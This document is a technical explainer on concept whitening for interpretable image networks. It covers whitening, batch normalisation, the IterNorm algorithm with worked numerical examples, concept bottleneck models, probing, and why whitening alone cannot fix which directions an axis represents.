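# Aligning Network Dimensions with Human Concepts by Normalisation: Whitening, IterNorm and Concept Whitening

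## What would it mean for one dimension to stand for one concept?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the scene in it, through a series of numerical steps called layers. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Nothing in training requires the numbers each layer passes to the next to mean anything to a person. Some researchers have tried to add such a requirement by changing how a layer normalises, or rescales, its numbers. Their main method is concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020). It aims to make one chosen number stand for "airplane", another for "bed", and likewise for other concepts. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on what "stand for" means.

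### Layers, axes and concepts

A hidden layer is a layer between a network's input and output. For each input, it produces a list of numbers called its activation vector, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$. Each position in the list is one dimension of the layer, also called an axis, unit or neuron. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer slides small pattern detectors called filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of numbers, one per location, and this map, called a channel, counts as one axis. To reduce the map to a single score per image, researchers average it, take its maximum, or do something in between.

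In this section, a concept is a property that people can name and label in examples, such as "airplane" or "striped". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more broadly, as any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units for which humans have no natural description. A network may well hold many units that humans can't describe, but concept whitening can only work with concepts people can name, because somebody has to collect the example pictures.

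Now suppose a layer has three units, and the photographs show only airplanes, birds and buses.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bird | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bus | 0 | 2 | 2 |

No single unit here stands for airplanes. Unit 1 responds equally to airplanes and birds, and unit 2 responds equally to airplanes and buses. But adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting unit 3 gives 4 for an airplane and 0 for everything else. The weights (1, 1, −1) define a direction in the layer, so the concept is present as a mixture of axes, and a person who inspected the units one at a time would miss it.

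Real networks have the same problem. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and not to some subtle look that cars and cats share. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. The problem compounds from layer to layer. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings.

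*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) tested how well filters in AlexNet, an early image classifier, represent about 1,200 concepts labelled in over 60,000 pictures. For each concept, it compared the best single filter in a layer with a weighted sum of all the layer's filters. In the last convolutional layer, the sum did at least as well for 88% of concepts when the task was to say whether the concept occurs in the picture, and for 76% when the task was to mark where. That alone is weak evidence that concepts are spread across filters, since a single filter is a weighted sum with one nonzero weight and should rarely win. There is stronger evidence in the size of the gaps, with the sum doing up to four times as well for some colours, and in the number of filters needed. For most kinds of concept, accuracy at detecting whether the concept occurs levelled off only at around 50 filters, though scenes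 needed only about 15.

Filters were also shared between concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of them were each the best available filter for 20 or more concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable there because there were nearly eleven concepts for every filter.

### Correlation, and what batch normalisation does

Two axes can carry overlapping information, and the basic measure of this is covariance. For quantities $a$ and $b$,

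$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = E[ab] - E[a]\,E[b],$$

where $E$ means the average over inputs. Covariance is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. In the toy layer, with the three kinds of photograph equally common, units 1 and 2 each average 4/3 and their product also averages 4/3, so their covariance is 4/3 − 16/9 = −4/9. Each has variance 8/9, which makes the correlation −1/2. A layer with $d$ dimensions has a $d \times d$ table of such covariances, the covariance matrix, with the variances on its diagonal.

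Statistical independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Two quantities are independent if knowing the value of one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Independent quantities have zero correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. For example, let $a$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let $b = a^2$. Their covariance is zero even though $a$ determines $b$. Whitening removes only correlation, which measures linear relationships, so whitened dimensions can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways.

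Many image networks already contain a layer that tidies the activations a little. This is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. During training it takes each dimension separately, computes its mean and variance over the current mini-batch (the small group of examples in one training step), and centres and scales the values:

$$\hat{z}_k = \frac{z_k - \mathrm{mean}(z_k)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(z_k) + \epsilon}}, \qquad y_k = \gamma_k \hat{z}_k + \beta_k.$$

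Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$, so it can undo the normalisation where that helps. After training, fixed statistics replace those of the mini-batch.

Ioffe and Szegedy considered full whitening, which would also remove the correlations between dimensions, but decided against it because it requires a lot of computation and is not differentiable everywhere. A mini-batch is also likely to have fewer examples than the layer has dimensions, in which case the covariance matrix has no inverse.

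In the toy layer, centring and scaling turn unit 1's values of 2, 2 and 0 into 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Airplanes and birds still tie on unit 1, and its correlation with unit 2 is still −1/2. Because batch normalisation treats each axis separately, it cannot change which pictures are grouped together on an axis, and at most it reverses their order when $\gamma_k$ is negative.

People would instead like a disentangled representation, in which separate factors of variation (an object's shape, its colour, its position) sit on separate dimensions. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) acknowledges that "disentangled" has no agreed definition, and works with the idea that each dimension ideally captures a different factor. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports a more useful division into three criteria: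 how many factors each dimension captures, how many dimensions it takes to describe each factor, and how much information about the factor a single dimension holds. A layer can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and none of them measures how the rest of the network uses the dimension.

### Four senses of correspondence

Suppose a layer's first axis is labelled "airplane" and photographs come in four kinds, with these values on that axis and one other. The remaining axes carry no information about airplanes.

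| Photograph | Axis 1 ("airplane") | Axis 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane in the sky | 3 | 1 |
| Airplane in a hangar | 3 | 1 |
| Blue bed | 2 | 0 |
| Brown dog | 0 | 0 |

In the weakest sense, **detection**, the axis value is higher for inputs that show the concept than for those that do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both airplanes score 3 on axis 1 and nothing else scores above 2, so the axis has an AUC of 1.

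**Exclusivity** requires that the axis reveal no more about other concepts than the concept's own label would. Airplanes often appear with sky, so even a perfect airplane label carries some information about sky, and the axis may carry that much too. But the bed and the dog are both labelled "no" for airplane, while axis 1 gives them 2 and 0, so axis 1 alone is enough to tell the blue picture from the brown one. The AUC doesn't detect this because it depends only on how positives rank against negatives.

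Chen and colleagues trained an airplane axis in the second layer of a network and found that its top-ranked images generally showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. In the early layers, a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis. They reasonably present this as a finding about how a shallow layer approximates airplanes, but it also clearly shows that the axis was not exclusive to airplanes.

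**Containment** means that the concept's information lies on its axis and cannot be recovered from the other axes. Airplane is not contained in axis 1, because a probe (a small model that learns to predict a concept from a network's activations) could still find every airplane from axis 7 if axis 1 were deleted.

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, test for containment with two probes, one inside the part of the layer assigned to a concept and one outside it. They applied two standard methods for locating gender in the language model BERT's encodings of short biographies. Each method found a part from which a probe could read gender as well as from the whole layer. With one of the methods, a simple linear classifier, a second probe could still read a substantial amount from outside that part. BERT evidently stored gender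 redundantly, and neither part deserved to be called *the* gender part. (They call the outside accuracy "leakage". Confusingly, work on concept bottlenecks uses that word for the opposite fault, extra information inside a concept's representation.)

**Use** means that the later layers treat the axis as the concept when they compute the output. Suppose the network's score for "airfield" is five times axis 7, with no weight on axis 1 anywhere. Then setting axis 1 to any value would not change the output.

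There is good evidence that networks store information they do not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest model with 82% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did practically as well on a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In a further test on the ordinary data, starting with random vectors instead cut the accuracy from 84% to 60%, which is still above chance. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as settled that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the network causally uses it.

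To test whether a network uses an axis, one has to change the axis's values and watch the output. Chen and colleagues shuffled the values of an axis among test pictures and measured how much the error grew. Shuffling the airplane axis hurt the recognition of airfields but made almost no difference to bedrooms. It is harder to tell whether the axis mattered for airfields because it represents airplanes, since if it also carries information about the colour blue, shuffling scrambles that as well.

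Axis 1 fails all of the last three tests, but an axis can pass some of them and fail others. If axis 7 were removed and the airfield score depended on axis 1, the airplane axis, instead, containment would be restored and the network would rely on that axis, but a blue bed would also count as two-thirds of an airplane.

### Why people want the correspondence

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a network. She might want to know whether the network graded a case as severe because the joint space looked too narrow. Or she might see that the network mistook an X-ray artefact for a bone spur, and want to correct that one error and get a new grade. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from pixels, so it gives her no way to do either.

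Detection alone is not enough for either of her requests, and the two need different properties. To read a reason for the grade off an axis, she needs use and exclusivity. If the axis does not feed the grade, it is not a reason for it, and if the axis also carries something besides the concept, that may be the real reason. To correct a concept by hand, she also needs containment, because a second copy of the bone spur concept elsewhere in the layer would still influence the grade after she had fixed the first.

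Finding faults requires only a loose match to the concept, because a suspicious result only shows somebody where to look next. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ranked pictures of neckties by their similarity to a "model women" concept, and the top three all showed women in neckties. They suggest using such rankings to reveal bias in the example pictures used to define a concept.

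### Fitting a vector afterwards, or building the concept in

Kim and colleagues leave the trained network unchanged. They run pictures of striped things and random pictures through it, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations in one layer. About 30 pictures of a concept were enough in some of their experiments. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector for "striped". In the toy layer above, (1, 1, −1) could serve as the concept vector for "airplane". They then test whether a tiny step along the "striped" vector raises the network's score for, say, "zebra", and report the fraction of zebra pictures for which it does.

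This method can be applied to any concept at any time, without retraining the network. But it always returns a vector, even for a random set of pictures, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose scores do not consistently differ from one half. Chen and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that the method assumes a layer in which a concept's examples sit together in one easily separated region, which ordinary training gives no reason to expect.

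The alternative is to build the concept in during training, most famously with a concept bottleneck model. The network first predicts a set of labelled concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone, so $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the picture to $k$ concept scores and $f$ maps the scores to the answer. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a penalty for each wrong concept. On knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, their models graded slightly better than a standard network. On bird photographs with 112 attributes, the best version misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the standard network. The error in predicting the attributes was about 3%, against 9% for linear probes on the standard network. This is decent evidence that building a concept in during training achieves something that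 fitting a probe afterwards does not.

A concept bottleneck model needs a concept label for every training picture, though, and even then a component may encode more than its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that training rewards each component for predicting its concept but never penalises it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire picture and still satisfy the objective. This makes correcting a concept by hand less reliable, because changing its component may also change whatever else the component encodes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds that the part of the network that computes the answer comes to rely on the extra information, so replacing a wrong concept with the right one has less effect than it should.

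*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests this by giving models both correct and deliberately wrong concept values. Models that scored higher on the paper's measure of how faithfully the bottleneck represents the concepts improved more with the correct values and worsened more with the wrong ones. This is consistent with their answers depending on the concepts, although a bottleneck with more capacity might produce the same pattern.

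Concept whitening also builds concepts into the network, but constrains it less than a bottleneck does. The example pictures can come from a separate dataset, so the main training set needs no concept labels. The layer keeps its unnamed axes alongside the named ones, and later layers can use any of them. Accuracy is therefore less at risk than in a bottleneck, but the later layers don't have to get their information about airplanes from the airplane axis.

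## How do whitening and IterNorm change a layer?

Concept whitening first removes the correlations between a layer's axes, which batch normalisation leaves in place. It does this with IterNorm, an algorithm that other researchers had designed to make networks train faster. IterNorm removes the correlations only approximately, and the approximation can be rough in a layer with hundreds of channels.

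### From standardising to whitening

Take two channels that each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Batch normalisation has nothing left to do here, since both channels are already centred and scaled. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Plotting one channel against the other gives a cloud of points stretched along the diagonal. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the long and short directions of that cloud, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. Here the long direction is the sum of the channels, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 1.8, and the short one is their difference, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with variance 0.2. In general $\Sigma = D \Lambda D^T$, where the columns of $D$ are the eigenvectors and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues.

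Whitening makes the variance 1 in every direction. It divides the sum direction by $\sqrt{1.8}$ and the difference direction by $\sqrt{0.2}$, which makes the cloud round, and a round cloud has no correlation. PCA whitening stops there, with the sum and the difference as the new axes. ZCA whitening then turns the cloud back to the original axes:

$$\Sigma^{-1/2} = D \Lambda^{-1/2} D^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.49 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.49 \end{pmatrix}.$$

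So the new channel 1 is 1.49 times the old channel 1 minus 0.75 times the old channel 2, and it still has a correlation of 0.89 with the old channel 1. There are infinitely many whitening matrices, because a round cloud stays round under any rotation. Of these, the ZCA matrix moves the points least, measured by total squared distance.

Whitening turns channel values of 1 and 1 into 0.75 and 0.75, and values of 1 and −1 into 2.24 and −2.24. It therefore shrinks what the two channels have in common and magnifies the differences between them.

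Some layers cannot be whitened. In the toy layer of airplanes, birds and buses, the three units always add up to 4, so the activations have no variance in the direction $(1, 1, 1)$. The covariance matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of 0 in that direction, and whitening would have to divide by its square root. Adding batch normalisation's $\epsilon$ to every eigenvalue makes the division possible, but the variance in that direction stays 0. The same problem occurs in a real layer when the mini-batch is too small.

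### Decorrelated batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy decided against full whitening in 2015, but Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*. Their layer computes $\Sigma$ from each mini-batch, finds its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and uses them to whiten the batch. During training, the layer also passes gradients, which are used to update the weights, back through all of these steps. Earlier methods had instead treated the whitening matrix as a set of parameters, which could make training unstable.

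PCA whitening works badly in a network because its axes can change order from one mini-batch to the next, which Huang and colleagues call stochastic axis swapping. Suppose two standardised channels have a correlation of 0.05 in one mini-batch and −0.05 in the next. In the first batch their sum has the larger variance and becomes axis 1, but in the next batch their difference does. The later layers then receive the same picture's activations with the axes exchanged. A four-layer network with PCA whitening did about as well as random guessing on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. ZCA whitening avoids the swap because it always rotates the data back to the original axes, and the network trained much better with it than with no whitening.

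Finding the eigenvectors remained a weak point. The gradient formula contains the term $1/(\sigma_i - \sigma_j)$ for every pair of eigenvalues, which becomes very large when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. The calculation is therefore least stable when the channels are already almost white. For example, two standardised channels with correlation $\rho$ have eigenvalues $1 + \rho$ and $1 - \rho$, so at a correlation of 0.001 the term is 500.

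Full whitening also requires a lot of data. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 separate variances and covariances, and the layer has to estimate all of them from each mini-batch. The number grows with the square of the number of channels, which is why *Group Whitening* (2021) concludes that whitening over a batch needs large batches to work well. (Its own proposal is to whiten within each example, so that the batch size no longer matters.)

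In 2018, Huang and colleagues addressed this by dividing the channels into groups, usually of 16, and whitening each group separately. This takes less computation and needs less data, but it leaves any correlation between groups in place. They still judged that replacing every batch normalisation layer in a residual network, a common image classifier design with shortcut connections between layers, would take too much computation, so they replaced only one. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, this lowered the error of a 50-layer residual network from 24.87% to 24.29%.

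### IterNorm, step by step

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, found a way to avoid eigenvectors altogether. IterNorm approximates $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ by Newton's iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication, and graphics processors are very good at that. Let $X$ be a mini-batch with $d$ channels and $m$ examples. In a convolutional layer, each location in each picture counts as one example. The algorithm then runs as follows:

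1. Subtract each channel's mean, which gives $X_C$.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, $\Sigma = \frac{1}{m} X_C X_C^T + \epsilon I$.
3. Divide it by its trace, $\Sigma_N = \Sigma / \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues.
4. Start with the identity matrix, $P_0 = I$.
5. Repeat $T$ times: $P_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(3P_{k-1} - P_{k-1}^3 \Sigma_N\right)$.
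6. Undo the scaling of step 3: $\Sigma^{-1/2} \approx P_T / \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$.
7. Multiply $X_C$ by this matrix to get the output.

The iteration never turns the eigenvectors, because every $P_k$ is built only from the identity and $\Sigma_N$. Each direction just gets longer or shorter, independently of the rest. Weng, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Modulate Your Spectrum in Self-Supervised Learning*, accordingly treat IterNorm as a function that acts on one eigenvalue at a time, and this makes it easy to analyse. Let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of $\Sigma_N$, and let $v_k$ be the variance that the output would have in that direction if the algorithm stopped after $k$ steps. Step 5 then reduces to

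$$v_k = \frac{v_{k-1}\,(3 - v_{k-1})^2}{4}, \qquad v_0 = \lambda.$$

A variance of 1 stays at 1, and a variance between 0 and 1 rises at every step without exceeding 1. Convergence is very fast close to 1, where each step shrinks a shortfall of $e$ to about $\frac{3}{4}e^2$. It is slow far below 1, because each step multiplies the variance $v$ by $(3 - v)^2/4$, which can't exceed 9/4. A direction that starts with very little variance therefore needs many steps to get near 1.

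Newton's iteration is sure to converge if every eigenvalue lies between 0 and 2, and dividing by the trace guarantees this. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and $\epsilon$ keeps them above zero. After the division they add up to 1, so none of them can exceed 1. The division is needed because a layer's activations can have any scale. If both channels in the example above were twice as large, the larger eigenvalue would be 7.2. Without the division, two iterations would take the variance in that direction from 7.2 to 31.8 and then to about 6,560.

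At test time there may be only one picture to classify, and its output should not depend on the other pictures in its batch. IterNorm therefore keeps running averages of the mean and the whitening matrix during training. After each mini-batch it moves both averages a small fraction of the way towards the new values, and it freezes them when training ends. The layer is then a fixed matrix multiplication and a shift, which a programmer can merge into the neighbouring convolution so that it adds no computation.

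Averaging the whitening matrix over batches adds an error, because the average of several inverse square roots is not the inverse square root of the average. Suppose a direction has variance 0.5 in half of the batches and 1.5 in the others. Its true variance is 1, so it needs no stretching. But the exact stretch factors for the two kinds of batch are 1.41 and 0.82, which average 1.12, so at test time the direction would have a variance of 1.24 instead of 1.

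*An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) recommends averaging the covariance matrices instead and computing the whitening matrix once from the result. In an 18-layer residual network with IterNorm in about half of its normalisation layers, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.26% to 71.62%. Chen and colleagues describe the older procedure for concept whitening, in which the layer averages the means and whitening matrices.

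### Two channels with a correlation of 0.8

The trace of the example's covariance matrix is 2, so the trace-normalised eigenvalues are 0.9 for the sum of the channels and 0.1 for their difference. If these variances are $a$ and $b$ after some steps, the correlation between the output channels is $(a - b)/(a + b)$.

| Steps | Variance of the sum | Variance of the difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
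| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.992 | 0.210 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.409 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.687 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.003 |

The sum of the channels is essentially whitened after two steps. Their difference takes longer, and the channels stay correlated until it is whitened too. The correlation is still 0.19 after three steps, but five steps are plenty.

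### Five steps in a wide layer

With 512 channels, five steps whiten the layer much less completely. The 512 eigenvalues of $\Sigma_N$ add up to 1, so they average 1/512. After five steps, a direction that starts at this average has a variance of only 0.11, because it has been stretched by a factor of 7.4 instead of the 22.6 required for a variance of 1. Ten steps would bring the variance to 0.996.

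A small variance does no harm if every direction has it. If all 512 eigenvalues were equal, every direction would end with a variance of 0.11, and the channels would be uncorrelated, with less variance than intended. Uneven variances can leave the channels correlated. A direction that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.995 in five steps, about nine times the final variance of a direction that starts at 1/512. The ratio was originally 51, so the result is closer to white but still far from it. If those two directions were the sum and the difference of two channels, the channels' correlation would fall only from 0.96 to 0.81.

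Whitening channels in groups helps IterNorm get closer to full whitening within each group. In a group of 64 channels the average eigenvalue is 1/64, and five steps bring it to 0.59, where full whitening would bring it to 1. But IterNorm then does not remove correlations between channels in different groups.

IterNorm usually runs for five steps. Huang and colleagues (2019) chose that number after trying zero, one, three, five and seven, and the code published with *Group Whitening* also defaults to five. For concept whitening, Chen and colleagues refer to IterNorm's algorithm, which doesn't fix the number of steps. *torch_concepts.nn.ConceptWhitening*, a reimplementation in PyTorch Concepts for the PyTorch library, defaults to five, but the original experiments may have used a different number. The number of steps can make a considerable difference. With ten, the two channels in the last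 example would end with a correlation of about 0.002 instead of 0.81.

The whitening step in a concept whitening layer doesn't guarantee that the layer's axes are uncorrelated. Anyone who relies on that property can check it by computing the covariance matrix of the layer's output on test images.

### Why stop early?

For Huang and colleagues (2019), incomplete whitening was an advantage. They were worried about the noise that comes from estimating a covariance matrix on a small sample. To measure it, they put the same example into many different mini-batches and recorded how far its normalised outputs scattered around their average:

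$$\Delta(x) = E\,\big\lVert \hat{x} - E[\hat{x}] \big\rVert.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the output for example $x$, and $E$ is the average over mini-batches. This quantity is called stochastic normalisation disturbance. A little of it can help a network generalise, but a lot slows training.

On simulated data, exact whitening disturbed the outputs far more than batch normalisation did, especially with many dimensions. Exact whitening stretches the directions of smallest variance the most, which also amplifies any error in estimating them. IterNorm with five steps mostly leaves those directions unstretched, and in high dimensions it disturbed the outputs even less than batch normalisation did.

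Part of that advantage is probably due to scale. The measure is an absolute distance, so smaller outputs scatter less even if they are no more reliable, and IterNorm's outputs are smaller when there are many dimensions, as the 0.11 above shows.

Better evidence that stopping early helps comes from an experiment with almost no batch noise. Huang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with all 60,000 training examples in every batch. Exact whitening still trained more slowly than IterNorm and did worse on the test set. Their explanation is that directions with very little variance may contain mostly noise, which exact whitening amplifies. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, IterNorm trained slowest with zero steps and with seven, and seven also gave a clearly higher test error.

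This is a sensible compromise for speed and accuracy, but it may work poorly for finding concepts, because a concept that is rare or only faintly represented in the layer may well lie in a direction that IterNorm barely stretches.

### What IterNorm achieved, and later repairs

IterNorm was faster than its predecessor, decorrelated batch normalisation. With 128 channels, one forward and backward pass took 13.9 milliseconds instead of 35.0. One training step of a whole VGG network, an older convolutional design, took 0.34 seconds instead of 1.37.

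IterNorm also improved accuracy modestly. In four training set-ups on CIFAR-10, its test error was 0.53 to 1.11 percentage points lower than batch normalisation's. On ImageNet, replacing one normalisation layer of a 50-layer residual network with IterNorm cut the error from 23.95% to 23.28%, and adding another IterNorm layer near the output lowered it to 22.91%. In an 18-layer network, replacing every normalisation layer was hardly better than replacing only the first.

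In these experiments, Huang and colleagues measured errors, training speed and noise, but did not examine what any axis represented. Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use whitening to align a layer with concepts.

Zhang, Nezhadarya and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Whitening Batch Normalization*, criticise IterNorm for restarting Newton's iteration from scratch at every training step.

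Weng and colleagues found a more serious failure in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. The network can do this using only a few directions of its output while the rest shrink to nothing. Exact whitening prevents this by forcing every direction to have equal variance. IterNorm mostly did not prevent it. The recurrence above suggests this is because a direction with almost no variance still has almost none after a few steps. Weng and colleagues solved the problem by adding a penalty on IterNorm's output.

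Cho, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization*, did not reproduce the accuracy gains in every test. When they replaced every batch normalisation layer in a 56-layer residual network with a whitening layer, the error on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset rose from 27.06% to 27.53%. They attribute this to the layer's usual position, right after a convolution. Some convolutions turn, for example, 64 channels into 256 by taking weighted sums. The 256 new channels can vary in at most 64 independent directions, so the other 192 directions have no variance to whiten, and stretching them only produces noise.

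IterNorm can be made more stable by putting it immediately before a convolution and dropping the learned scale and shift that normally follow normalisation. With eight IterNorm steps, the test loss was extremely unstable in the usual arrangement but stable in the new one. In a 56-layer network with a modified type of convolution, the new arrangement reduced the error on CIFAR-100 from 28.38% to 27.20%, while batch normalisation gave 28.37%.

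Cho and colleagues also measured how much of the whitening remains at the next convolution. The activations usually pass first through the learned scale and shift and then through an activation function, which typically sets negative values to zero. Correlation between channels increased about fivefold over these steps. Their measure, as defined, does not subtract the channel means, so some of the increase is probably just due to the values no longer being negative. Still, whitening applies to the layer's immediate output, and the next convolution may receive channels that are correlated again.

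## Why does whitening alone not give an axis a meaning?

A whitened layer has no correlation between its axes, but the same would be true if the axes pointed in any other set of perpendicular directions. Whitening therefore cannot settle which directions the axes should take. The proof takes two lines. If a matrix $W$ whitens data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then $W \Sigma W^T = I$. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$,

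$$(Q^T W)\,\Sigma\,(Q^T W)^T = Q^T (W \Sigma W^T)\, Q = Q^T Q = I,$$

so $Q^T W$ whitens the data too.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) also show the converse in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, that every whitening matrix is an orthogonal matrix times $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. Whitening therefore leaves only the rotation (including reflection) undetermined. A linear transformation of 512 channels has 262,144 entries, and whitening imposes 131,328 conditions on them, which still leaves 130,816 free choices.

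Kessy and colleagues compare five common ways of making these choices. PCA whitening, for example, puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first few axes. None of the five considers what an axis means. ZCA keeps the new axes close to the old ones, but this does little to give them meaning, because the old axes are simply whatever the preceding convolution produced. If the convolution had rotated its output, ZCA would return the same whitened vectors, rotated in the same way.

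For example, take two whitened axes, one for stripes and one for red, and four equally common kinds of picture. The last two columns show the same pictures after the axes are rotated by 45 degrees.

| Picture | Stripes axis | Red axis | Turned axis 1 | Turned axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped red | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Striped blue | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Plain red | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Plain blue | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

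Both pairs of axes have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, so both satisfy the whitening condition. But turned axis 1 gives striped blue and plain red the same value. It detects stripes with an AUC of 0.875, but it detects red with the same AUC, so the score does not show that the axis represents stripes.

### Independence can fix the rotation

The two pairs of axes do differ in one respect, which is that the original axes are independent while the turned axes are only uncorrelated. On the original axes, knowing whether a picture is striped doesn't help predict whether it is red. On the turned axes, any picture with a value of 1.41 on axis 1 has a value of 0 on axis 2.

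Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture $x = As$ of independent sources $s$, where $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix, and it tries to recover the sources. Many ICA methods whiten the data first. They then only have to find an orthogonal matrix, as *FastICA with Learned Scores from the Empirical Characteristic Function* (2026) explains, which is why *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as "only half ICA".

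To find the rotation, ICA needs a measure of dependence that goes beyond correlation. One such measure is the multi-information, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual axes (their uncertainty in bits) minus the entropy of all the axes together. It is zero only when the axes are independent. In the table, the stripes and red axes have 1 bit each and 2 bits together, so their multi-information is 0 bits. The turned axes have 1.5 bits each and still 2 bits together, so their multi-information is 1 bit.

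*A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) works through a search of this kind with two sources, one with a two-peaked distribution and one with a single peak. The multi-information of the whitened data, computed at every angle, reaches zero at 45 degrees and again after each further quarter turn. A quarter turn only swaps the axes and flips the sign of one, so ICA can recover the sources but not their order or sign. *Independent vector analysis* (2025) considers this limit harmless in most applications, but it matters more here because someone would still have to work out which axis represents stripes and whether a high value means striped or plain.

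The method also fails if two or more sources are Gaussian (follow a bell curve). Independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a round cloud, whose axes stay independent however they are rotated. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) states that the mixing matrix can be recovered, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a single Gaussian source does no harm because there is no other Gaussian to mix it with.

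Hidden layers fit these assumptions poorly. Concepts such as airplane and sky aren't independent. A layer may also represent more concepts than it has axes, whereas this form of ICA allows exactly one source per axis.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

Photographs are not linear mixtures of the things in them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can identify independent factors, even non-Gaussian ones, from unlabelled data if the mixing can take any form.

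Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $h$, from the range of $z$ onto itself, such that $h(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$ and yet

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

In other words, changing any one of the original factors changes all of the new ones. The proof constructs such a map:

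1. Replace each factor's value by its percentile, which makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. The factors now form a perfectly round Gaussian cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

The rotation doesn't change the distribution of a round Gaussian cloud, so undoing the first two steps restores the original distribution. For example, two uniform factors with values 0.9 and 0.5 become 1.28 and 0 when converted to standard Gaussian values. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. If the first original factor drops to 0.5 while the second stays the same, both new factors drop to 0.5. Linear ICA could distinguish uniform sources from their rotations, but not from factors made by converting the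 sources to Gaussians, rotating them and converting back.

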